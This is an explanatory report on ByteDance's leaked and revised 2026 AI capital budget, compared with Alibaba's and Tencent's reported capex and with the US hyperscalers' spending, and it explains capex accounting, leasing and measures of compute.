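# ByteDance's 2026 AI capital budget compared with Chinese and US technology companies

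## What is an AI capital budget, and what does it buy?

An AI capital budget is the amount a company plans to spend, usually over one year, on long-lived assets for AI: chips, servers, the buildings that house them, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Accountants call this capital expenditure, or capex. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had a preliminary capex plan of 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for 2026, most of it for AI. This figure is hard to compare with the budgets of other Chinese and US technology companies because companies define capex differently and a dollar buys more computing in some places than in others.

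The companies are buying AI compute, the processing capacity to train and run AI models. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers using huge quantities of data. Inference means running the finished model each time a user asks it something. Much of the equipment can do either job, so a capital budget seldom shows how much is for each.

### The seven companies

| Company | What it does | Accounts |
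| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | Runs the video apps TikTok and Douyin, the Doubao chatbot and a cloud business | Private; publishes none |
| Alibaba | Runs Chinese shopping sites and a large cloud business; makes the Qwen models | Public company; publishes accounts |
| Tencent | Runs the messaging app WeChat, video games and a cloud business; makes the Hunyuan models | Public company; publishes accounts |
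| Amazon | Sells goods online and rents out computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Public company; publishes accounts |
| Microsoft | Sells Windows and Office software and rents out computing through Azure | Public company; publishes accounts |
| Alphabet | Owns Google: search, advertising, YouTube and Google Cloud; makes the Gemini models | Public company; publishes accounts |
| Meta | Sells advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Public company; publishes accounts |

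Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, an analysis by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), applies the term to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold 65% of the world cloud market. It classes Meta as a "quasi-hyperscaler" because Meta's data centres are comparable in scale but mainly serve its own apps. Here, "hyperscalers" refers to all four companies.

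### One server in the accounts

Suppose a company pays $300,000 for a server and expects to use it for six years. Its capex rises by the full $300,000 in the year of purchase. Because the company has swapped cash for a machine that still has value, it spreads the cost over the six years, deducting $50,000 from profit each year. This yearly charge is called depreciation, and the six years are the server's useful life. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the price of a popular server built on Nvidia's H200 chip higher, at about $450,000.

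Reported profit depends on useful life, which is an estimate. The same server would cost $75,000 a year if it were depreciated over four years. When Google lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in 2023, it expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by about $3.4 billion, Data Center Dynamics reported. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) cites the investor Michael Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the assumed lives are unreasonable.

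The server adds $300,000 to capex whether it lasts three years or eight, so capex is a steadier basis than profit for comparing what companies spend. Useful life still determines how soon the company must spend the money again. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a very large American data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, with capital costs spread over the equipment's life. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

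### Where the money goes

The most expensive item is the AI accelerator, a chip built to do the calculations AI models require. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia is the leading designer. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a server typically joins four to eight GPUs. Thousands of servers fill a data centre.

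Alphabet breaks down its capex on earnings calls. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $51.4 billion, the vast majority on "technical infrastructure". *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company as saying that about 65% of that infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years, and 35% on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Three months earlier, according to S&P Global (2026), Alphabet planned to spend about 60% on servers and 40% on data centres and networking. The two splits group networking differently, so they do not show a shift from buildings to servers.

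For a finer breakdown, Carpinelli and colleagues estimated the cost of installing an Nvidia NVL72 rack in an American data centre. The rack is a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors.

| Item | Cost per rack | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server rack, including GPUs and their memory | $3.00 million | 67% |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million | 12% |
| Cooling and ventilation | $0.38 million | 8% |
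| Building | $0.24 million | 5% |
| Land | $0.12 million | 3% |
| Other | $0.24 million | 5% |
| Total | $4.50 million | 100% |

The table's figures for the smaller items are rough. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts cooling at 15–20% of the total, about twice the share in the table, and networking at 3–5%. Estimates of computing hardware's share agree more closely. Epoch AI attributes $30 billion of a typical $44 billion project to computing hardware, or 68%. The brokerage Bernstein put the hardware at $3.4 million of a $5.9 million rack, or 58%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of an AI data centre's cost therefore goes to equipment that its owner expects to replace within several years.

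Memory has no separate line in the table because it comes inside the accelerator, but it is a large expense. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly, made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, up from 52% in early 2024. Those costs are what the chip's designer pays for parts, and the buyer also pays the designer's profit. When memory prices rise, capex can rise without buying more computing power. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that higher component prices had added to its spending in the previous quarter.

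Running costs are small by comparison. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack costs $4.5 million to install and $190,000 a year to run, including electricity and maintenance. Capex is therefore a reasonable, though imperfect, first guide to how much computing a company is adding.

### Owning, leasing and renting

A company can get hold of the same rack in several ways, and the choice changes its capex.

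- A company that buys equipment owns it and adds the full price to capex. Depreciation then spreads the cost over later years.
- A finance lease is a long lease that the accounts treat much like a purchase on credit. Microsoft includes these leases in capex, even though it pays the landlord over many years, while some companies leave them out.
- An operating lease is an ordinary rental, such as a building taken for part of its life. The payments are running costs and stay out of capex.
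- A company can also rent cloud capacity, meaning finished computing that a provider supplies by the hour or under a longer contract. The provider records the capex, and the customer records only a running cost.

How a lease is classified depends partly on the asset's estimated life. Under American rules, one test is whether the lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease meets this test if the building has 15 years of life left, but if the building has 25, the lease covers only 60% of its remaining life and may count as an operating lease. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. It said that more of its future leases would therefore fall outside capex, and it adjusted its capex forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, although its underlying investment plans had not changed.

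Renting cloud capacity can keep even more AI spending out of a company's capex. In October 2025, Amazon's list price for an NVL72 rack was $762 an hour, or about $6.7 million for a full year, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Large customers negotiate discounts, so few pay that much. A customer who rented a rack for a year at list price would have spent more than the $4.5 million it takes to install one, but would have reported no capex. S&P Global notes that even Alphabet was supplementing its own data centres with outside cloud capacity in 2026 because it could not build fast enough.

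### From plan to payment

Spending figures also differ in how firm they are. ByteDance's number began as an internal plan that people who knew of it leaked to a newspaper. As a private company, ByteDance does not have to confirm the plan or say when it changes.

Guidance is a public company's forecast of its spending or results. It carries more weight because executives must answer to investors for it, but it can also change. On its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Alphabet forecast capex of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. By July it had raised the range to $195 billion to $205 billion. It had spent $131.95 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, so about a third of the year's figure was still a forecast.

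Reported capex, the spending a company announces after a quarter ends, rarely matches the cash it paid out. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft reported capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, and paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. Without the leases, its capex was $35.4 billion, which is $0.4 billion less than the cash it paid. Timing can account for small differences like this, because companies often receive equipment in one quarter and pay for it in another. Microsoft also cited timing and leases when its cash payments grew faster than its capex in the following quarter, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese newswire report. Amazon states its guidance in cash terms, so its forecast does not measure quite the same thing as Microsoft's.

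A compute prepayment is cash a company pays in advance for computing capacity or equipment. It may appear in capex only on delivery, or never if the company bought a service. A purchase commitment is a signed promise to buy, and most of the cash may not be due for years. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capex guidance for the year. Adding them to capex would count much of the same spending twice as deliveries arrived.

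Two further measures, free cash flow and capital intensity, show how heavily capital spending weighs on a company. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital spending, though companies adjust the definition in different ways. Microsoft's operations generated $55.4 billion in the June quarter. Subtracting the $35.8 billion it paid in cash for capital spending leaves $19.6 billion, which does not account for the new finance leases. Capital intensity is capex as a share of revenue or of operating cash flow. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter capex was 121% of operating cash flow and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) puts revenue for the quarter at $127.58 billion, so capex was 40%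 of revenue.

A company can make a profit of $26.2 billion and still run short of cash because it pays the full price of a $300,000 server at about the time of purchase but deducts only a sixth of that price, or $50,000, from its profit each year.

### Counting the computing itself

Analysts measure what an AI capital budget buys by the number of chips, their calculating speed and the electrical capacity of the data centers that hold them, because the dollar figure measures only how much a company spends.

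Counting chips is simple, but it gives weak and strong chips equal weight. This is a serious flaw when comparing Chinese and US companies, which have different hardware because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

Comparing chips by computing speed corrects for this. Engineers measure that speed in floating-point operations per second, roughly the number of calculations a chip can do on decimal numbers each second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about a thousand trillion at the precision common in training. Many comparisons convert every chip into "H100 equivalents", so 100,000 chips that run at 40% of the H100's speed count as 40,000. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares 11 AI data centres in this way, along with their power needs and capital costs. The conversion usually uses a chip's maximum speed, but real work runs slower, by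 an amount that depends on memory, networking and software.

Electrical capacity, in gigawatts (billions of watts), is often the easiest of the three for an outsider to estimate, because power connections and cooling plant are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Microsoft says it added one gigawatt across all its data centres in the June 2026 quarter. At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack, one gigawatt holds about 5,900 racks, or some 430,000 GPUs. Nvidia puts the cost per gigawatt higher, at $50 billion to $60 billion.

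Some of that disagreement comes from different expectations about future chip costs, and some comes from different definitions of a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, it can refer to the power used by the GPUs alone, by whole servers, by all the computing equipment, or by the entire site, including cooling and lighting. The GPUs draw only about 40% of a site's power. For the same kind of building, Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Gigawatts also don't measure chip efficiency, so a site full of inefficient chips can use as much electricity as one with better chips but do fewer calculations.

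## What did ByteDance plan to spend in 2026, and how did the plan change?

Outsiders know ByteDance's capital budget only through leaks. The leaked figure was 160 billion yuan in December 2025. By late May 2026 it was as much as $70 billion, roughly three times as much. The budget probably did grow, but some of the difference may come from sources describing different budgets.

### The December plan

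The Financial Times first reported the plan on 22 December 2025. According to Zhang and Xing, in *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that ByteDance had a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2026. The newspaper rounded this to $23 billion. A Reuters dispatch, *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (Shah, 2025), converted it to $22.74 billion at 7.0366 yuan to the dollar. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment.

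The new plan was less than 7% higher than ByteDance's 2025 spending on AI infrastructure, which the same people put at about 150 billion yuan. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, an article from a Chinese financial news outlet, gives 80 billion yuan as ByteDance's AI capex in 2024. If that figure is right, spending nearly doubled in 2025, and ByteDance then planned a much smaller increase for 2026.

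The 150 billion yuan figure for 2025 may not reflect actual spending, because it also began as a budget. In January 2025, Reuters' *ByteDance plans $20 billion capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (2025) cited two people who said the company had budgeted over 150 billion yuan for the year. Much of it was for AI, and about half was to be spent abroad, mainly on data centres and networking equipment. Eleven months later, the Financial Times's sources gave almost the same amount. Either ByteDance kept very close to its budget, or the sources were repeating the budget rather than reporting what the company had spent.

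The sources said that 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) of the 2026 budget, or 53%, was for advanced AI processors. The other 75 billion yuan has no public breakdown. Buildings in China probably account for little of it, because ByteDance rents most of its space there. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the company occupies about a fifth of the country's completed data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. ByteDance also spends billions of dollars leasing data centres overseas, where it can legally use Nvidia's best chips. Most of this rent would be an operating cost on top of the 160 billion yuan.

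### The trial order for Nvidia chips

When the plan leaked, ByteDance did not know which chips it could buy. President Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip less powerful than its newest models. China's government had not yet allowed any company to import it, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). Invezz's *TikTok owner plans $23B investment in AI capex* (2025) cited one person familiar with the plans, who said ByteDance wanted a test order of about 20,000 H200s at around $20,000 each.

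Such an order would cost $400 million, or about 2.8 billion yuan, which is 3.3% of the processor budget and less than 2% of the whole plan. At the same price, the full 85 billion yuan would buy about 600,000 H200s. The order was large only relative to what Nvidia had ready to ship. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B* put the first shipments to all Chinese customers at 40,000 to 80,000 chips, so ByteDance's test order would have taken a quarter to a half of them. By August 2026 the company had received about 10,000, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

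The Financial Times's sources also said that ByteDance could raise its capex significantly if it could buy H200s freely. On 31 December the South China Morning Post reported, from a second leak, that ByteDance would spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025, provided that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. Rajan covered the report for Reuters, which again could not verify it, and de Sa-Mota (2026) repeated it for investors in *AI Daily* on 2 January. American Bazaar added that the chip budget was part of ByteDance's wider capital plan for 2026 and was subject to change.

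The two leaks describe the 85 billion yuan figure differently. The Financial Times reported it as the 2026 budget for AI processors of every make, while the South China Morning Post reported it as 2025 spending on Nvidia chips alone. Both could be true if ByteDance planned to keep its chip spending roughly flat and add to it only if H200 sales opened up. One set of sources may also have attached the number to the wrong year.

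### ByteDance's earlier denials

ByteDance had disputed similar leaks a year before. In December 2024 The Information reported that the company expected to invest over $20 billion in AI chips, data centres and other hardware in 2025, and planned to spend up to $7 billion on Nvidia chips. A spokesperson called the claims about Nvidia purchases inaccurate, according to TechNode (2024). The next month the Financial Times put the 2025 budget for AI infrastructure at $12 billion. Lv reported in *ByteDance Denies TikTok Owner Plans to Invest USD12 Billion in AI Infrastructure* that a company representative called this incorrect too. Reuters published its figure of 150 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) later that week.

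Three news organisations had thus given budgets for the same year that ranged from $12 billion to more than $20 billion. The denials are not good evidence that the leaked figures were too high, because a figure can also be incorrect by being too low, and by December 2025 the Financial Times was itself using 150 billion yuan for that year. The episode suggests that any single leak about ByteDance has a wide margin of error, even one with two sources.

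### The revisions of May 2026

On 9 May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance had raised its planned capex for the year to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who compared the new figure with a preliminary plan from late 2025 for 160 billion yuan of AI capex. Their account is the best support for the December figure, but it isn't proof, because the two newspapers may have spoken to the same people.

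One of Feng's sources attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips. Only the first would give ByteDance more computing power, so some of the extra 40 billion yuan would have gone on paying more for the same equipment, though nobody has said how much.

Beijing had still not approved imports of the H200 when ByteDance raised the budget, so access to that chip was not one of the reasons for the increase. The company had also shifted a larger share of the budget to Chinese-made chips. Feng describes this as common practice among Chinese technology companies, which want to reduce political risk and follow Beijing's call to use more domestic semiconductors.

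ByteDance was also expanding abroad. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* lists a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The Thai project alone would cost more than the December budget, so ByteDance must be spreading the cost over several years or keeping part of it outside its own capex.

Eighteen days after the South China Morning Post's story, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing much higher capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's. The company planned to pay for much of this out of profit. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* gives the range in Bloomberg's report as 400 billion to 500 billion yuan and adds that spending could reach $100 billion in 2027.

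The increase sounded more certain as other outlets repeated the news. Bloomberg wrote that ByteDance was "considering" and "discussing" it, while Asia Tech Review wrote that the company had "committed" to it. Bloomberg's wording is safer to rely on. Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, a short item for investors and a weak source, describes the figures as preliminary and subject to quarterly review. In mid-August, 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) relayed a newer Bloomberg report that ByteDance was still only considering the $70 billion. The $100 billion for 2027 depended on good economic and business conditions. A ByteDance spokesperson did not comment.

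Equipment takes months to order, deliver and install, so a company still weighing a $70 billion budget in August had little time left to spend it by December.

| Date of report | Year covered | Amount | Compared with the December plan | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 2025 | Over 150 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) | About 0.9 times | Earmarked |
| 22 December 2025 | 2026 | 160 billion yuan ($22.7 billion) | 1 | Preliminary plan |
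| 9 May 2026 | 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) | At least 1.25 times | Raised plan |
| 27 May 2026 | 2026 | 400–500 billion yuan ($59–74 billion) | 2.5 to 3.1 times | Under discussion |
| 27 May 2026 | 2027 | $100 billion (about 680 billion yuan) | About 4.2 times | Possible if conditions stay good |

The comparisons in the table are in yuan. In dollars the growth looks slightly faster, because the yuan rose by about 4% against the dollar between December and May.

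### Why the two May figures differ

The two May reports are technically consistent, because "more than 200 billion yuan" is a minimum and "as much as $70 billion" is a maximum. But the figures are still about $40 billion apart, which is more than ByteDance spent in all of 2025 by any account.

The reports may cover different kinds of spending. The South China Morning Post's sources compared their figure with a plan for AI capex, whereas Bloomberg described the company's total capital spending. The figures for 2025 also suggest this. Asia Tech Review and Rallies, both drawing on Bloomberg, give about $25 billion, while the Financial Times's 150 billion yuan is about $21 billion. Bloomberg's sources may have counted offices, ordinary servers or other assets that the Financial Times's sources left out. But the $4 billion difference in 2025 is too small to explain the $40 billion difference in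 2026.

Two other explanations are more likely. ByteDance's ambitions may have grown very quickly in the spring of 2026, or $70 billion may have been the highest option executives were discussing while the approved budget was closer to 200 billion yuan. The second explanation fits the August report better, since the larger figure was still undecided then. For comparisons with other companies, 200 billion yuan is therefore the better estimate of what ByteDance had planned, and $70 billion is an upper limit.

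As of early December 2026, ByteDance has not published what it actually spent. The closest evidence comes from The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, which cites three people with knowledge of the accounts. They said that profit fell slightly in the first half of the year although revenue rose by around 30%. This is consistent with heavy investment, but the amount of capex can't be worked out from it, because depreciation delays the effect of capex on profit, and research staff and rented computing reduce profit without adding to capex.

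The latest report concerns 2027. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are moving part of the money they had set aside for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). The shift changes who receives the money but may not change how much ByteDance spends.

### What ByteDance wants the capacity for

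The most visible use is Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, which shares its name with the family of models behind it. The chatbot had 75 million monthly users in China in January 2025, according to figures from the analytics firm QuestMobile cited by Reuters. Everlyn and colleagues put the number at 345 million in September 2026. The two counts may use different methods, but that can't fully explain growth of more than four times in 20 months.

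Companies measure chatbot use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. ByteDance's services handled more than 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, compared with 43 trillion at Google, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited in Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025). ByteDance's token volume was about 70% of Google's, but its computing needs may have been a different share, because a large model uses far more computing per token than a small one.

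ByteDance also needs capacity to train better models. Doubao was popular at the end of 2025, but Zhang and Xing note that ByteDance's open-source model trailed those of Alibaba and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, in independent tests. 丁 reports that the chief executive, Liang Rubo, told a staff meeting in August 2026 that ByteDance would keep developing its own language models and accept being behind in the short term. The founder, Zhang Yiming, has said the company should be willing to give up some short-term returns for long-term goals. One investor told the Financial Times that this is easier for ByteDance than for Alibaba or Tencent because ByteDance has no public shareholders.

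ByteDance also needs computing power for Seedance, its video model, which produces short clips from written descriptions. Everlyn and colleagues consider Seedance the best of its kind. Generating a clip usually takes much more computing than writing a paragraph, because the model has to produce many detailed images that fit together as a moving scene.

Some of the equipment serves other companies, which buy access to ByteDance's models and ordinary cloud computing through Volcano Engine, a competitor to Alibaba's cloud business. The servers these customers rent count towards ByteDance's capex. 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) links ByteDance's AI investment to both Volcano Engine and the company's language and video models. ByteDance wants to expand its sales to businesses. In 2026 it split up Feishu, its office software business, and merged the parts into the Doubao and Volcano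 Engine teams. Liang told staff that business customers had become more important and that over 90% of Feishu's new customers were also buying its AI products.

ByteDance's oldest use of AI, and the one that gets the least attention, is in its video apps. Capacity's *ByteDance signals major AI infrastructure push with $23bn investment plan* (2025) points out that TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, rely on machine learning to choose the next video, find content that breaks the rules and match advertisements to viewers. Douyin still brings in most of ByteDance's revenue. These machine-learning systems were running long before Doubao appeared in 2023, and ByteDance would have to keep buying servers for them even if it had never built a chatbot.

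## How much are Alibaba and Tencent spending?

Tencent's capex was 166 billion yuan (about $25 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and Alibaba's was roughly 146 billion yuan. These figures are much more reliable than ByteDance's because both companies publish accounts. They also make it doubtful that ByteDance is still China's largest spender.

### Alibaba's capital spending

Alibaba's capital spending rose 47%, from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion, in the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Most of the increase went on cloud computing and data centres.

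| Period | Alibaba's capex (billion yuan) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | Reported |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | Reported |
| October 2025–March 2026 (two quarters) | About 56 | Annual total minus the two quarters above |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | Reported |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | Reported |

Splitting the 56 billion yuan evenly gives about 28 billion for the March 2026 quarter and about 146 billion for January to September. The even split is a guess, and Alibaba's spending varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The total for the 12 months to September 2026 is about 174 billion yuan however the 56 billion is split. A year earlier, Alibaba put its AI and cloud capex over the previous four quarters at about 120 billion, so spending has grown by around 45%.

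Only part of this growth is extra AI computing. Alibaba (2026) attributed the jump in the June quarter partly to higher prices for many chip components and the timing of its purchases. It was also buying more CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server, because it expected customers to use more AI agents. Agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching files or running a program, and much of that work runs on CPUs rather than AI accelerators.

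Alibaba gave the same reasons for the September quarter and added that it was expanding its computing capacity faster, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Its capex was still about 25% lower than in the June quarter. The timing of purchases can explain a drop like that, so the combined total is more informative. Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan over the two quarters, 68% more than in the same six months of 2025.

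### The plan to spend 380 billion yuan

In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. This was more than it had spent on such infrastructure in the previous decade. Spread evenly, that is about 32 billion yuan a quarter.

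Alibaba is spending much faster than its three-year, 380 billion yuan plan implied. Its capex from April 2025 to September 2026 was about 244 billion yuan, or 64% of the plan in half the time, if the three years are counted from April 2025. This figure covers all of Alibaba's capex, so it may include some assets outside the plan. At the last two quarters' average of 59 billion yuan per quarter, Alibaba would spend the remaining 136 billion by spring 2027, almost a year early.

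In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the 380 billion target "might be on the small side", according to TMTPost's *Alibaba Shares Dip Despite Stronger AI-Driven Cloud Sales for September Quarter*. Orders from cloud customers were growing faster than Alibaba could install servers.

In September 2026, Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu set a longer-term target of 20 gigawatts of global data-center capacity by 2032, according to China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026). 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*, a Chinese commentary on the target, cites estimates from Goldman Sachs and others that Alibaba Cloud has about 4 to 6 gigawatts now. On those estimates, Alibaba would have to grow its capacity to roughly three to five times its current level in six years.

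Citi raised its forecasts of Alibaba's capex in response to the 20-gigawatt target, according to 科创板日报's *花旗：因数据中心扩建上调阿里巴巴资本支出预期* (2026). The new forecasts are 258 billion yuan in 2027, 283 billion in 2028 and 282 billion in 2029, which are 13%, 41% and 57% higher than before. The old forecasts work out at about 228, 201 and 180 billion, so Citi had previously expected spending to fall after 2027.

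At American prices, which Bernstein estimates at $35 billion per gigawatt, the full expansion of another 15 gigawatts would cost about $525 billion, more than four times the three-year total in Citi's new forecasts. The totals differ partly because the target date is three years after the forecasts end. Citi also assumed that Alibaba would share the cost with partners, so a data centre could count towards the 20 gigawatts without all of its cost appearing in Alibaba's capex.

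### Wu's warning in November 2026

Wu cast doubt on the target two months after Alibaba set it. On 19 November he told investors that government policies on computing had changed greatly in several regions and would affect Alibaba's data-centre plans. 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) connects this to the chip export rule that the US had announced three days earlier. According to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, Wu said that, based on an initial assessment, Alibaba might lower the 20-gigawatt target and reduce capex to some extent. He didn't give a new figure for either. He also expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the following year, down from 53% in the September quarter.

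News reports of the call disagree about when spending will peak. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) quotes Wu as saying that investment will be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and 钛媒体 reports the same dates. But *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports him as saying that Alibaba is already "moving past the period of heaviest investment". The first version is more credible because two outlets give it with specific dates and it fits Wu's forecast that Alibaba's cash flow will not turn positive until the second half of 2028.

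Alibaba could spend more in 2027 than in 2026 and still build less than it had intended, because its lower target is for 2032. Wu expects T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design subsidiary, to supply the vast majority of the company's new AI chips after 2027, and he promised heavier investment in Chinese chips and their supply chain. Alibaba's spending after 2027 will therefore depend partly on how quickly T-Head can get its chips made.

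### What Alibaba wants the capacity for

Alibaba earns most of its computing revenue through its cloud business. The cloud and chip division had revenue of 61 billion yuan in the September quarter, and sales to outside customers grew by 64%. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of that, or 29%. The buyers include AI developers that rent servers to train and run their own models, internet companies, carmakers, banks, and robotics and biotechnology companies. Alibaba cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that it had the largest share of China's AI cloud market in 2025, at 38.1%.

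Alibaba also needs computing power for its Qwen models. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 饶 reports that Qwen4-Max followed in September. Alibaba's consumer chatbot, the Qwen app, can shop and order food for users through the company's other services. By August, 250 million people had used it for shopping at least once.

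The division that makes Qwen had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter and lost 10.5 billion, partly because the app had become more expensive to run. Revenue is a poor measure of how much computing the division uses, since a free chatbot can use thousands of servers and earn almost nothing. Alibaba doesn't publish how it divides its servers between Qwen and its cloud customers.

Wu argues that spending has to come before growth because a cloud company can't sell capacity it hasn't built. He expects to recover the cost of AI computing within three years, half the six-year life that Google assumes for its servers. If he is right, the remaining years would be profitable even if the equipment aged faster than planned. But this is an executive's forecast, and it depends on customers continuing to rent older chips at good prices.

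### Tencent's capital spending

Tencent began 2026 spending about as much as Alibaba, then sharply increased its spending. *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026) reports capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter and 166.2 billion in the first nine months. BOFIT puts the second quarter at about 53 billion, which leaves about 32 billion for the first quarter.

| Quarter | Capex in 2025 (billion yuan) | Capex in 2026 (billion yuan) | Change |
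| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | About 27.5 | About 32 | About +15% |
| April–June | About 19 | About 53 | About +180% |
| July–September | 13.0 | 81.4 | +527% |
| Nine months | About 60 | 166.2 | +179% |

The approximate figures for 2025 are worked out from the growth rates that Tencent and the press reported.

The 527% increase looks so large partly because the third quarter of 2025 was unusually weak. Tencent's capex that quarter was 12.98 billion yuan, 24% less than a year earlier and over 32% less than in the previous quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). Management said that full-year spending would be below its guidance but above 2024's. It attributed the shortfall to a shortage of AI chips rather than a change of strategy, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps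 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* adds that the shortage held back growth in mainland China, while Tencent continued to install Nvidia chips abroad.

If Tencent had spent about 23 billion yuan in that quarter, its quarterly average for the first half of 2025, the increase a year later would have been around 250%. So the weak quarter accounts for about half of the headline percentage. Quarterly capex also rose two and a half times between the first and third quarters of 2026, and the weak quarter doesn't affect that comparison.

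### Tencent's forecast for 2027

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told investors in November that the company's quarterly cash capex had reached its peak and would stay near that level through 2027, then probably fall. His forecast, reported in 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026), covers cash paid rather than reported capex. Tencent paid 65.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, 16 billion less than its reported capex, and this excludes large prepayments for computing. Four quarters at 65 billion would total about 260 billion yuan in 2027, almost the same as Citi's forecast for Alibaba.

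Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects 2028 to be easier, partly because the company will by then have built the infrastructure for its new AI businesses and can keep using the same servers to train models and answer users. He also thinks equipment prices, which are high in 2026 and 2027, will fall sharply in 2028. If he is right, Tencent is choosing to buy when prices are highest because it would rather have the capacity now.

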